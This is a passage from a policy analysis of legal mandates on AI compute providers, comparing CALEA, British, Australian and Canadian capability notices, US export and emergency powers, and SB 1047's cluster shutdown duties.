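Resellers and landlords need narrower duties. A reseller should have to identify its customers and record what they rent, because the cloud company that supplies it may know only the reseller. A landlord should have to record its large tenants and how much power they use, but should not have to meter or stop jobs on machines it cannot log in to. The FCC covered both broadband and VoIP companies because one company alone might not have all the information, and the same reason applies here.

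This definition would still leave out companies that run finished models on rented machines. The cloud company's records would show how much those companies used its machines, but not who their users were. That is a sensible limit for a mandate mainly concerned with training.

### Keeping the definition up to date

A fixed threshold would soon be out of date. Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, it would grow about 36-fold (3.3³) in three years, so a cluster that just met the 10²⁰ threshold in October 2023 would have about one thirty-sixth of its original share of the world's capacity by October 2026.

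Congress could make the threshold rise automatically, but it would have to choose which measure of growth to use. If the threshold rose 3.3-fold a year, 10²⁰ would become 3.6 × 10²¹ after three years. Bogaart and colleagues report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and at that rate the threshold would be 1.6 × 10²¹. An automatic increase also makes sense only if the largest clusters are the only ones that matter. A cluster that could train a dangerous model in 2023 can still do so after other companies build bigger ones, and better training methods may let it train a more dangerous model.

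SB 1047 would have let a state agency set a new operations threshold for covered models from 2027, with the old threshold staying in force until the agency acted. That is a better approach, because someone has to look at the evidence and a delay does not leave a gap in the law. But the bill fixed the capacity threshold for a computing cluster at 10²⁰ operations per second.

A federal law could require an agency to review both the rate and the number format every year, publish its reasons and invite comments. Congress could set upper and lower limits on the threshold so that the agency could neither extend the mandate to ordinary web hosts nor exempt everyone. The law could also let the agency add new kinds of providers that do the same job as covered ones, as CALEA does. The test should be whether a provider can supply enough computing to train a model above the threshold, regardless of whether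 its business resembles that of a 2026 cloud company.

Companies also need to know whether a mandate covers them before they build. In 2006 the Justice Department wanted the FCC to require or strongly encourage companies to ask whether CALEA covered a new service well before launching it. The FCC refused, saying this would discourage innovation, but it let companies and police ask for an expedited ruling if they were unsure. A similar voluntary procedure would work well for compute, where a company planning a cluster near the threshold could get a ruling before ordering the chips.

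## Notices to single companies in the United Kingdom and Australia

A government can avoid most of the problems with definitions by imposing duties on one company at a time. British law does this with a technical capability notice, which requires a named company to build or keep a specified capability. This is still a capability mandate, because the company must have the capability ready before any warrant arrives. Unlike under CALEA, a company has no duty until a minister gives it a notice.

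### How a British notice works

Section 253 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* gives the power to the Secretary of State, in practice the Home Secretary. The minister must consider the notice necessary to ensure that the company can help with surveillance warrants or with authorisations to obtain data, and must consider its demands proportionate. The company can be outside the United Kingdom. The government's *Notices regime code of practice* (2025) describes the procedure:

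1. Officials, including intelligence staff, talk to the company informally, often long before any notice. The minister must then consult it formally about the cost, feasibility and design of the capability.
2. The minister weighs the likely benefits, the number of users, the cost, the technical feasibility and the effect on the company. The minister must also consider whether less intrusive means would work, and the public interest in secure networks. The notice can contain only obligations listed in regulations that Parliament has approved.
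3. A Judicial Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees surveillance powers, reviews whether the notice is necessary and proportionate. If the judge refuses approval, the minister can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, whose refusal is final.
4. The company receives the notice and a deadline for each step. It must not tell anyone that the notice exists without the minister's permission.
5. The company can send the notice back for review. A technical board examines the feasibility and cost, a judge examines proportionality, and the minister then confirms, changes or withdraws the notice. This must take no more than 180 days unless the minister, the judge and the company agree to extend it.
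6. The notice lapses after two years unless the minister renews it, which requires new consultation and a judge's approval.

The judge in the third step applies the principles of judicial review, broadly asking whether the minister's conclusion was lawful and reasonable. This check is weaker than deciding the question afresh, but CALEA has no equivalent because Congress imposed CALEA's duty on every carrier at once.

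The government must make an "appropriate contribution" to the company's costs, and each notice states how much. The company has to agree the sum before it starts work, and may have to be audited before it gets the money. This avoids two of CALEA's problems, because companies don't wait years to learn whether the government will pay, and officials can see what the work cost. But the minister decides what is appropriate, so a company may not recover all its costs.

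A notice can also require a company to remain able to remove encryption that it applied itself, if that is reasonably practicable. CALEA does not require a carrier to decrypt communications if it does not hold the key, whereas the UK government may want a company without the key to change that.

### Advance warning of product changes

Amendments passed in 2024 gave the government a second instrument, the notification notice. A company that receives one must tell the minister before it makes specified changes that would materially reduce its ability to help with warrants. The code's examples include keeping data for seven days instead of six months, closing a service, and making a major update to its network. Companies with fewer than 10,000 users are exempt.

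A notification notice gives the minister time to prepare a capability notice, though it does not let the minister block the change. A company that asks for a review of a capability notice does not have to comply with it in the meantime, but it must not make any change that would harm its existing ability to help. A company about to launch stronger encryption might therefore have to wait six months for the review to finish, so in practice the two rules together come close to a power to delay a product.

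*Comments to UK Home Office Codes of Practice* (2025), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, asked the government to limit notification notices to changes that demonstrably and significantly affect lawful access. This limit seems sensible because the code gives even the "introduction of new functionality" as an example of a relevant change.

### The Apple dispute

Apple's Advanced Data Protection creates and stores the encryption keys for a user's iCloud data on the user's devices. Apple never holds the keys, so it cannot read the data even with a warrant. In early 2025, newspapers reported that the UK Home Secretary had given Apple a notice requiring it to keep the ability to read users' data.

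Apple withdrew the feature in the United Kingdom that February. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that Apple withdrew it from all British users, whereas *Finally, Apple can reveal the UK backdoor demand* (Six Colors, 2026) describes a restriction on new users. Martin thinks Apple effectively complied with the notice by removing the feature from the country, which would mean it met the demand without building a way into the feature.

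Apple also challenged the government before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the only British court that can hear certain national security cases. The government wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but the tribunal refused and in April 2025 disclosed the parties and the power in dispute. Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals brought a parallel claim.

According to the tribunal's later judgment (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026), Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced in August 2025 that the United Kingdom had agreed to drop its demand. On October 1 the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

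Two members of the US Congress then wrote to the tribunal to ask for more openness. According to their letter, the British government had allowed Apple to brief the US Attorney General and the Vice President, but had forbidden it to discuss the matter in more detail with Congress. A secret notice can thus stop a global company from telling its own country's legislature what another government has asked of it.

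On November 19, 2026, the tribunal confirmed that the UK government had given Apple a technical capability notice, and found that the government had not shown that doing so would damage national security. *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the judges' remark that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about the notice.

The contents of the notice are still secret. A government spokesperson told Martin that it "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the police and intelligence agencies. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and the main hearing should take place in the first half of 2027. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that people outside the United Kingdom could still turn the feature on as of November 21, according to Apple's support page.

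A compute provider could respond to a notice in the same way. If a government required it to be able to read work protected by confidential computing, it could stop offering that protection in that country. Developers who wanted the protection could then rent accelerators elsewhere, much more easily than an ordinary person could move a phone backup abroad.

### Australia's three instruments

Australia's Assistance and Access Act of December 2018 has a voluntary instrument and two compulsory ones.

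| Instrument | Who issues it | Must the company comply? | Can it ask for a new capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance request | The head of a police or intelligence agency | No | Yes |
| Technical assistance notice | The head of a police agency or of ASIO, the domestic intelligence service | Yes | No, only for help the company can already give |
| Technical capability notice | The Attorney-General, with the Communications Minister's approval | Yes | Yes, but not one for removing encryption |

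Australia's assistance notice is an order to assist, while its capability notice is a capability mandate. Before giving a capability notice, the Attorney-General must normally consult the company for at least 28 days. The company can ask for a technical expert and a retired judge to assess the notice, but no judge has to approve it, unlike in the United Kingdom. The Australian law is milder on encryption, however, because a capability notice cannot require a company to build a way to remove it.

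Companies generally comply at no profit and no loss, with the government covering their reasonable costs unless it decides that paying would be against the public interest. Australian companies must also keep notices secret, but they may publish how many they received over a period of at least six months.

#### What counts as a systemic weakness

No Australian request or notice may ask a company to build a "systemic weakness" into its products or stop it from fixing one. The Act defines this as a weakness that affects a whole class of technology, but excludes one that the company introduces selectively into technology connected with a particular person. The Act also bars help that would create a material risk of outsiders accessing other people's secure information.

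Suppose the police want a company to send a doctored software update to one suspect's phone. Those on the government's side argue that this is not a systemic weakness because only that phone changes. Critics reply that the company must first create an update that its phones will accept, and that anyone who steals it could use it against other people. Both descriptions are accurate, and the dispute is about whether the weakness lies in the altered phone or in the company's new ability to alter phones.

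The same question would arise over a tool that let a cloud company copy one customer's model weights. The company might use it on a single customer under a warrant, but an intruder could use it on any customer. A compute law with an Australian-style ban should therefore base its test on all the ways a function could be misused. A report of one customer's chip-hours would easily pass that test, but a tool for copying weights would fail.

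#### How often agencies have used the powers

Australian police and crime agencies made seven voluntary requests in the law's first seven months, up to June 2019, and 11 in the following year, according to the government's annual reports. They issued no compulsory notices in either period. These totals exclude the intelligence agencies and are too old to show how agencies use the powers now.

The early figures are still interesting because the government had presented the law as urgent. Agencies may not have needed to compel anyone. Companies may also have agreed to requests because they knew a notice could follow, in which case the compulsory powers had an effect without being used. We can't tell from the number of requests which explanation is right.

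James Renwick, then the independent monitor of Australia's security laws, reviewed the Act in 2020. He recommended that an independent tribunal approve compulsory notices, and that Parliament define the ban on systemic weaknesses more clearly.

### Canada's mixture of duties and orders

Canada has so far relied on a 1995 licence condition that covers only voice telephone calls. Bill C-22, which the government introduced in March 2026, would let the cabinet make regulations requiring every provider in a class of "core providers" to build specified capabilities. It would also let the Minister of Public Safety order any electronic service provider, core or not, to build a specified capability. The Government of Canada's *Supporting Authorized Access to Information Act* (2026) presents this as a way to avoid putting the same requirements on whole sectors, including small businesses.

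Under Canada's bill, as the House of Commons passed it, an individual order would last up to two years and would need approval from the Intelligence Commissioner, an independent overseer. The minister could pay compensation but would not have to. A company that broke an order could face a penalty of up to C$250,000 a day, compared with US$10,000 under CALEA.

A core provider that needed more time could apply for a temporary exemption from a rule, and the rule would not apply to it until the Canadian minister decided. Similar extensions repeatedly postponed CALEA, but the minister would normally have to decide within 90 days.

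Canada's Bill C-22 copies CALEA's exception for encryption that a provider cannot undo. But it also covers messaging services, which CALEA leaves out (Geist, 2026, *I Obviously Believe It Can*). Signal has told Parliament that it would leave Canada rather than compromise its service.

C-22 also bans systemic vulnerabilities, with an exclusion much like Australia's for risks that relate only to people under a warrant. Geist (2026) argues in *Three Fixes for Lawful Access* that the exclusion leaves room for orders to build access into a service. A Senate committee tightened the definition in November but kept the exclusion, as Geist (2026) reports in *Doubling Down on Metadata*. The committee also added a requirement that every obligation be necessary and proportionate, despite the objection of the bill's sponsor.

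The House passed the bill on June 18, 2026, after limiting its committee's line-by-line review to 30 minutes, according to Parliament Audit's *In a Single Day, the Lawful Access Bill Cleared Committee* (2026). The Senate rejected a stronger safeguard for encryption, then passed the bill on December 3 by 58 votes to 6. The bill is not yet law because the House must still consider the Senate's amendments.

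### Notices and blanket duties compared

| | Blanket duty, as in CALEA | Notice to one company, as in the United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every company in the category, needed or not | Only companies the minister chooses |
| Speed | Four years on paper, much longer in practice | Depends on the company; a review alone can take 180 days |
| Secrecy | The duty and the main disputes are public | The company may not reveal the notice |
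| Cost | Depends mainly on the age of the equipment | The minister sets a contribution for each notice |
| Fit to unlike companies | One standard for all, with exemptions | Terms negotiated with each company |
| Competition | Rivals have the same duty | One company may carry a burden its rivals do not |

Covering only one company per notice is less of a problem for compute than it was for telephones. If fewer than ten companies can host the training of a leading model, as Seferis and Fist assume, a minister could send a notice to all of them. But a developer could move to a company that has no notice, perhaps one the government has not heard of. Notices therefore work better alongside a general duty, such as registering large clusters, that lets the government identify which companies should receive them.

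Both approaches have been slow when companies object. CALEA's list of wiretap functions took seven and a half years to settle. The Apple dispute has lasted nearly two years, and the tribunal has not yet heard the main arguments. A notice is probably faster when the company cooperates, because nobody has to wait for an industry-wide standard.

Secrecy is the worst feature of the British system as a model for regulating compute. It prevents anyone outside the government and the company from examining a notice for faults, the way the police and civil liberties groups examined the J-Standard. The code's justification is that criminals who learned of a capability might switch to another company. This has some merit for wiretaps, although British intelligence officials argued in 2018 that criminals would not simply switch, and that the details would probably become public anyway. The argument is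 weaker still for compute, where a regulator can do most of its work openly.

Secrecy also hides any effect on competition. A notice can leave one company bearing a cost that its rivals escape, which telephone companies have long objected to. The government's contribution only partly offsets that cost, since it does not cover the loss of customers who leave. Apple lost a selling point in the United Kingdom, and the public cannot tell whether its competitors received similar notices. A blanket duty avoids this disparity but imposes a fixed cost on companies too small to bear it.

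Whether a general duty or a notice to a single company works better may depend on the function. Metering suits a general duty because a regulator has to add up figures from several providers, who must all count in the same way. Stopping a single job suits a notice better because a large cloud company, a landlord and a developer with its own cluster would each have to do it differently. A notice could set out a procedure for a particular site. Canada's two-layer bill would allow this division, though it has other purposes.

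### Running a metering order through a notice

Suppose the British government wants a cloud company to be able to total any customer's chip-hours within a day. The Act applies to "telecommunications operators", a term that includes cloud-based services, according to the code. An American provider with British customers would probably qualify. A developer that runs its own cluster in the United Kingdom might also qualify, because the definition covers anyone who controls a system there for transmitting communications, even if they don't sell a service.

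The UK's exemption for small companies would work badly for AI compute providers. The government will not require an interception or hacking capability from a company that serves fewer than 10,000 people. The number of people served is a reasonable measure of size for a messaging app, but a specialised AI cloud might have 200 customers and still operate 100,000 accelerators.

The next requirement is harder to meet. A capability notice must support another legal power, such as a warrant or an authorisation to obtain communications data (the who, when, where and how of a communication). The code's examples of such data include billing records that show the use of a communication system. Chip-hour records are billing records, but they measure computation, so a court might well decide that they fall outside the definition.

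A warrant for "equipment interference", the British term for official hacking, might fit better. It can cover data about how a system is working. One of the code's examples is how long a router has been active on a network, which is similar to the number of hours an accelerator has run. However, a hacking warrant would be a strange way to get billing information, and the small-company exemption would apply.

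The government would also need an accepted purpose. For communications data, the accepted purposes include national security, crime, public safety and preventing death or injury, but not AI safety. A request about one customer might still qualify on public safety or national security grounds if the government had evidence that the customer was building something dangerous. A request for routine totals for every large customer almost certainly would not qualify, because each request has to be necessary and proportionate. Without a change in the law, the figures would also have to go to an agency that already has these powers, and a body set up to test AI models is not an obvious candidate.

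Australia's definitions are at least as broad. They cover electronic services with even one user in the country, and they appear to cover companies that supply data-processing devices for use there, which could include a chip designer such as Nvidia. The accepted purposes are narrower. A capability notice must help with national security or with enforcing the law against serious crimes, meaning those with a maximum sentence of at least three years. Training a large model is not a crime, so a notice based on concern about what the model could do would have to be justified on national security grounds.

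Stopping a job is further from what these laws allow, because British capability notices and Canada's bill are both about giving agencies access to information. The closest British power is the national security notice, which can require a company in the United Kingdom to take almost any step the minister considers necessary for national security, including dealing with an emergency. The code's definition of an emergency includes an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare.

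With a judge's approval, a minister could try to use a national security notice to make a cloud company halt a training run. This would stretch the power well beyond the uses described in the code, such as routing messages securely for the intelligence services. The minister would have to consult the cloud company but not the developer training the model, and the company could not tell the developer about the notice without permission.

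AI safety is not in itself a ground for issuing a notice in the United Kingdom or Australia. A notice could address a particular AI danger only if that danger also counted as a threat to national security or, in the United Kingdom, to public safety. To use notices for ordinary oversight of AI training, a government would need its legislature to name that purpose and list the functions a notice could require.

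## US legal authority for duties on compute providers

No American official has the power to send a cloud company a notice like Britain's. An agency that wanted compute providers to build oversight functions today would have to rely on a law Congress wrote for another purpose, such as wiretaps, national emergencies, military supplies or exports. Several of these laws can make a provider check its customers or hand over information, but none clearly lets an agency make every large provider build something.

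### Why CALEA would not stretch far enough

CALEA exempts the business of storing and processing other people's information, which is what a cloud company does when it rents out accelerators. To apply CALEA to these companies anyway, the FCC would have to use the clause on switching or transmission services that replace local telephone service, as it did for broadband in 2005. That clause would be hard to apply to accelerator rental, which replaces a customer's own computers rather than its telephone line.

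The broadband order survived in 2006 because the D.C. Circuit deferred to the FCC. The Supreme Court ended this approach, known as Chevron deference, on June 28, 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. A fisheries statute let the government put observers on herring boats, and the agency in that case read it as also letting the government make boat owners pay for them. Without deciding who should pay, the Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means and may follow an agency's view only if they find it persuasive.

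The Court said that it was not reopening older decisions that had relied on deference, so broadband probably remains covered. It also accepted that Congress can expressly leave a decision to an agency. CALEA does this in part by having the FCC decide whether a service replaces telephone service and whether covering it is in the public interest. But a court would now decide for itself whether renting out processors counts as transmission. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, applied *Loper Bright* to the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and concluded that broadband was an information service, a category that cloud computing fits much more clearly.

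Even if the FCC won, CALEA would only require cloud companies to be able to intercept customers' communications, not to count operations or stop a job.

### Emergency powers over foreign customers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the basis for most American sanctions. Once the president declares a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the Act lets the president regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest and require records and reports about them. This reporting power makes the Act a natural basis for know-your-customer rules.

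In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) traces the order to the SolarWinds hack, in which attackers linked to Russia broke into government networks, and reports that industry resistance then stalled its implementation. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 revived the effort and added a requirement to report foreign customers who train large models.

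A rule that Commerce proposed in January 2024 would have required cloud companies to collect foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and internet addresses, and to try to identify the accounts' ultimate owners. When a provider learned that a foreign customer was training a large model, it would have had to report the expected amount of computing, the start and end dates, and details of the model and the customer's security, including past breaches. Commerce could also have used "special measures" to make a provider close an account or refuse to open one.

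Allison and Triolo note that providers can see when a customer uses a lot of computing, but would have to rely on the customer for much of the other information. The proposal would therefore have required providers to ask more questions, do more paperwork, and perhaps build new systems for collecting the answers, but not to build a way to check them.

The comment period on the proposed rule closed on April 29, 2024, and Commerce has not issued a final rule. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order, which had instructed Commerce to require the reports on training runs. Commerce could still finalize the identity-check requirement under the 2021 order.

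IEEPA's main weakness is that it depends on a foreign interest. An American developer that rents accelerators from an American cloud company for its own use would normally be outside its reach. Allison and Triolo also mention legal scholars' worry that presidents might overuse the Act until a court challenge weakened the whole sanctions system. That is a good reason not to base a permanent domestic oversight programme on it.

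### Reports under the Defense Production Act

For domestic companies, Biden's 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute meant to secure supplies for national defence. Developers of the most powerful models had to tell the government about their training plans, their protections for model weights and their models' safety test results. Any company that acquired or possessed a large enough computing cluster had to report the cluster's location and total computing power. This duty applied to both cloud companies and developers with their own machines.

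The legal basis for the reporting duties was section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require reports and records and inspect premises. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring the reports every quarter, but Trump revoked the executive order behind them before the proposal became final. The reporting duties had lasted less than 15 months.

Another president could bring them back just as quickly. But section 705 covers information the government needs to administer the Act, and a court that no longer defers to agencies might doubt that general AI safety fits a law about defence supplies. The section is also limited to obtaining information. Another part of the Act lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers', which might help it obtain accelerators but seems poorly suited to making a cloud company design a shutdown procedure.

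### Export rules that reach the cloud

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of sensitive technology. It advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing cloud computing was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore log in to accelerators in Malaysia without a licence, because it had not received any chips. BIS has since dealt with remote access mainly by attaching conditions to the chips.

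#### The January 2026 chip rule

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. BIS had presumed that it would refuse these applications, and now it considers them case by case if the exporter meets certain conditions. Several of these concern remote users:

- The exporter must submit a description of the know-your-customer procedures that the data centre receiving the chips will use to keep out prohibited users, such as military ones.
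- It must list any intended cloud customers that are located in, or have a parent company in, China, Russia, Iran or five other places.
- If the data centre rents out its chips, the exporter must verify that it will not pass model weights trained on them to anyone the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.

These conditions cover several oversight functions, but they require the American exporter to vouch for a data centre in China that it does not control. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year to add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes per application, which is hardly enough time for a serious check of a data centre's customers.

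An earlier rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would also have required licences to export the weights of some advanced models. BIS (2025) warned in the rule that cloud providers could be aiding a violation if they helped a foreign customer train such a model and the customer exported it without a licence. Providers were supposed to ask whether the customer planned to do so. BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

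#### The November 2026 remote access rule

The rule that replaced it took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a company to get a licence to export advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre supplying "a significant volume of computing power" to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

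Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), at one data centre or across linked ones. A chip's TPP is its peak rate in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H100 with 16-bit numbers:

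989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 accelerators

The result is about the same with 8-bit numbers, because the chip is twice as fast but each number is half as long. TPP also excludes the higher rates that manufacturers advertise for calculations in which half the numbers are zero. It therefore avoids most of the confusion over number formats in SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second. But the number format still matters for the newer B300, which scores higher with 4-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones. Using its highest score, about 220 B300s reach the threshold.

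The threshold is low. A customer with 760 H100s at 40 percent utilisation would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. BIS wants to limit Chinese companies' access to computing for running models as well as training them, so the threshold is a poor guide for a law about the largest training runs.

The rule also applies when a chip's use changes. If a data centre in Malaysia starts renting computing power above the threshold to a Chinese company, it needs a licence even if nobody planned the rental when the chips arrived. Data centres that already supplied such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or face future export restrictions. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable, and it expects companies to comment on how BIS adds up computing power across sites.

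#### Does the November rule make anyone build anything?

The rule requires data centres to investigate who owns their customers and to obtain a licence where necessary. It is a licensing rule supported by identity checks, and it does not directly require data centres to build oversight capabilities.

But a large operator can hardly comply without some of the same functions. It has to know which customers have Chinese parents and add up the computing power it supplies to them, including at linked sites. Under export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it if a company deliberately avoids learning the facts. An operator that chooses not to keep count therefore takes a risk. This is stricter than the 2024 proposal, which Lu read as letting a provider report little if it measured little.

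The rule does not require a licence for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that suggests products in an online shop. This exemption raises a harder problem, because somebody has to establish what the customer is running. Current workload classification methods are mostly designed to distinguish training from inference, not a shopping recommendation from a chatbot's answer, so data centres will probably have to rely on what customers declare.

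The rule covers chip exports and transfers of chips within foreign countries. It therefore seems not to cover a Chinese company that rents accelerators in Virginia, because no chip has left the United States.

#### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would close that gap by letting BIS control remote access itself. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The Senate received it the next day and sent it to the Banking Committee, the last step BillTrack50 records. A Senate version, introduced in December 2025, went to the same committee. In June, FDD Action still endorsed both as pending bills in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

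The *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". The word "negligent" could matter a great deal to providers, because a company that failed to check a customer might not be able to plead ignorance. The power the Act grants would apply only where using the item could pose "a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

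The bill would give BIS power over licences and penalties, but it would not require a provider to build anything. BIS could try to impose such a requirement through licence conditions. For example, it could refuse a licence unless a data centre could total each customer's chip-hours within a day, or unless it could cut off one customer without affecting the others. Such conditions are probably the closest existing law comes to a capability mandate.

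Export law also lets BIS act quickly. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS from the usual rulemaking procedure, so it could issue the January rule without first asking for comments. The Act also excludes the ordinary judicial review at issue in *Loper Bright*, which would leave a company fewer ways to challenge a condition, even a bad one. Any conditions would concern foreign customers or foreign sites, not an American developer training a model in Texas.

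### California's shutdown duty, clause by clause

California's vetoed SB 1047 came closer than any federal measure to imposing CALEA-style duties on compute providers. Section 22604 would have applied to anyone operating a computing cluster of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, whenever a customer used enough computing to train a model the bill covered. The duties below follow AGORA's copy of the final text.

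| Clause | What the operator would have had to do | Comparison with CALEA |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(1) | Obtain the customer's identity, contact and payment details, and business purpose | CALEA has no duty to identify customers |
| (a)(2) | Assess whether the customer intends to train a covered model | Carriers never have to judge what a call is for |
| (a)(3) | Validate the details and repeat the assessment each time a customer returns | No equivalent |
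| (a)(4) | Keep the internet addresses the customer used, with dates and times | Similar to call-identifying information, but CALEA requires access to it, not storage |
| (a)(5) | Keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the state Attorney General on request | CALEA requires a court order or other lawful authorisation |
| (a)(6) | Be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of whatever the customer uses to train or run models | A capability mandate, like section 103 |
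| (b) | Consider industry best practices and federal guidance | Weaker than section 107, because following a standard would not prove compliance |
| (c) | No duty, but the operator could set rules for customers to avoid collecting unnecessary personal information | CALEA requires carriers to protect privacy |

Most of this is know-your-customer regulation, and only clause (a)(6) is a capability mandate.

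That clause changed during 2024. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) described a duty to be able to shut down resources used to train a covered model. The final text added the word "promptly" and extended the duty to running models, including any under the customer's control. The June version also let the Attorney General ask a court for a full shutdown after harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The final version mentioned only "injunctive or declaratory relief" for violations of the law, so operators would have had to build the shutdown capability without knowing exactly who could order its use.

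The bill also left out details that had caused trouble under CALEA. It did not define "promptly" or specify how many customers an operator had to be able to shut down at the same time, or who would pay. Developers had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, but section 22604 did not require cluster operators to do the same. That is a serious omission because an operator might cut off a model that hospitals or banks rely on.

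On the other hand, SB 1047 dealt well with developers that own their machines. Section 22604 covered only clusters with customers, but section 22603 required every developer of a covered model, including one that owned its accelerators, to be able to shut down its training and the models it controlled.

The fines for operators were small, at up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, capped at $10 million for related violations. An operator renting out 16,000 accelerators at $2 an hour each would earn $50,000 in about an hour and a half. But the Attorney General could have sued as soon as an operator lacked the required procedures, whereas fines under CALEA begin only after a court has ordered a carrier to comply.

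### Whom newer laws and bills cover

The states that have since passed laws on advanced AI regulate developers rather than compute providers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, kept SB 1047's plan for a public computing cluster but dropped the duties on private cluster operators. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027, on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), by the news site The Paypers. Illinois also requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A cloud company such as Google has to comply because it develops advanced models, not because it rents out accelerators.

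Congress has three main proposals before it, none of which was law as of December 4, 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would not set binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
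- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some harms. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

As Transformer describes them, the main duties fall on developers and their models, not on companies that only rent out the machines. A regulator might still need independent figures on computing to check whether a developer was keeping to the SAFE AI Act's limits on growth. None of the three appears to contain anything like section 103 of CALEA.

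AI companies signed a voluntary agreement with the White House on September 29, 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. These commitments cover how the companies run themselves, not what they must know about their customers. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, three of the five American companies that own most of the world's AI computing power, are not among the six. An auditor could test whether Google can stop a customer's job, but the reported commitments do not require that test.

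### Constitutional limits

A new statute could provide the needed legal authority, but it would still have to comply with the Constitution. Three constitutional limits matter most for compute providers.

#### Searches of business records

The Fourth Amendment protects companies as well as individuals from unreasonable searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city ordinance that required hotels to show police their guest records on demand. The Court objected that a hotel owner who refused could be arrested on the spot, with no chance to have a neutral person review the demand first. The hotels did not dispute the duty to keep the records.

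A compute law could therefore require providers to keep customer and usage records, but it should let them challenge a demand for those records before they are penalized for refusing. SB 1047's clause on giving records to the Attorney General "upon request" might have been open to challenge if operators could be penalized for refusing before they had that chance.

It is less clear whether the government could require automatic reports. In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld a rule requiring banks to report large cash transactions. In 2019, however, a federal judge in New York blocked a city ordinance that would have made Airbnb hand over data on all its hosts every month. The judge thought that demanding everyone's records regardless of suspicion was probably an unreasonable search. Reports on the few customers above a high computing threshold look more like the bank rule, while monthly reports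 on every cloud customer look more like the New York ordinance.

The customer would probably have a weaker Fourth Amendment claim than the provider. The Supreme Court has held that the amendment doesn't protect bank customers' interest in records their bank keeps about them. It made an exception in 2018 for long-term records of a mobile phone's location, because they reveal so much about a person's life. The number of chip-hours a company bought reveals far less, although courts might treat detailed readings from inside a chip differently.

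#### Compelled speech

Courts generally let the government require businesses to disclose plain facts, so a duty to report chip-hours is probably safe under the First Amendment. A duty to give opinions is riskier. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit sided with the social media company X against a California law that made platforms report how they defined categories such as hate speech. A law that made a cloud company publish whether it considered a customer's project dangerous could face a similar challenge. A duty to assess the customer privately, as in SB 1047, would be easier to defend.

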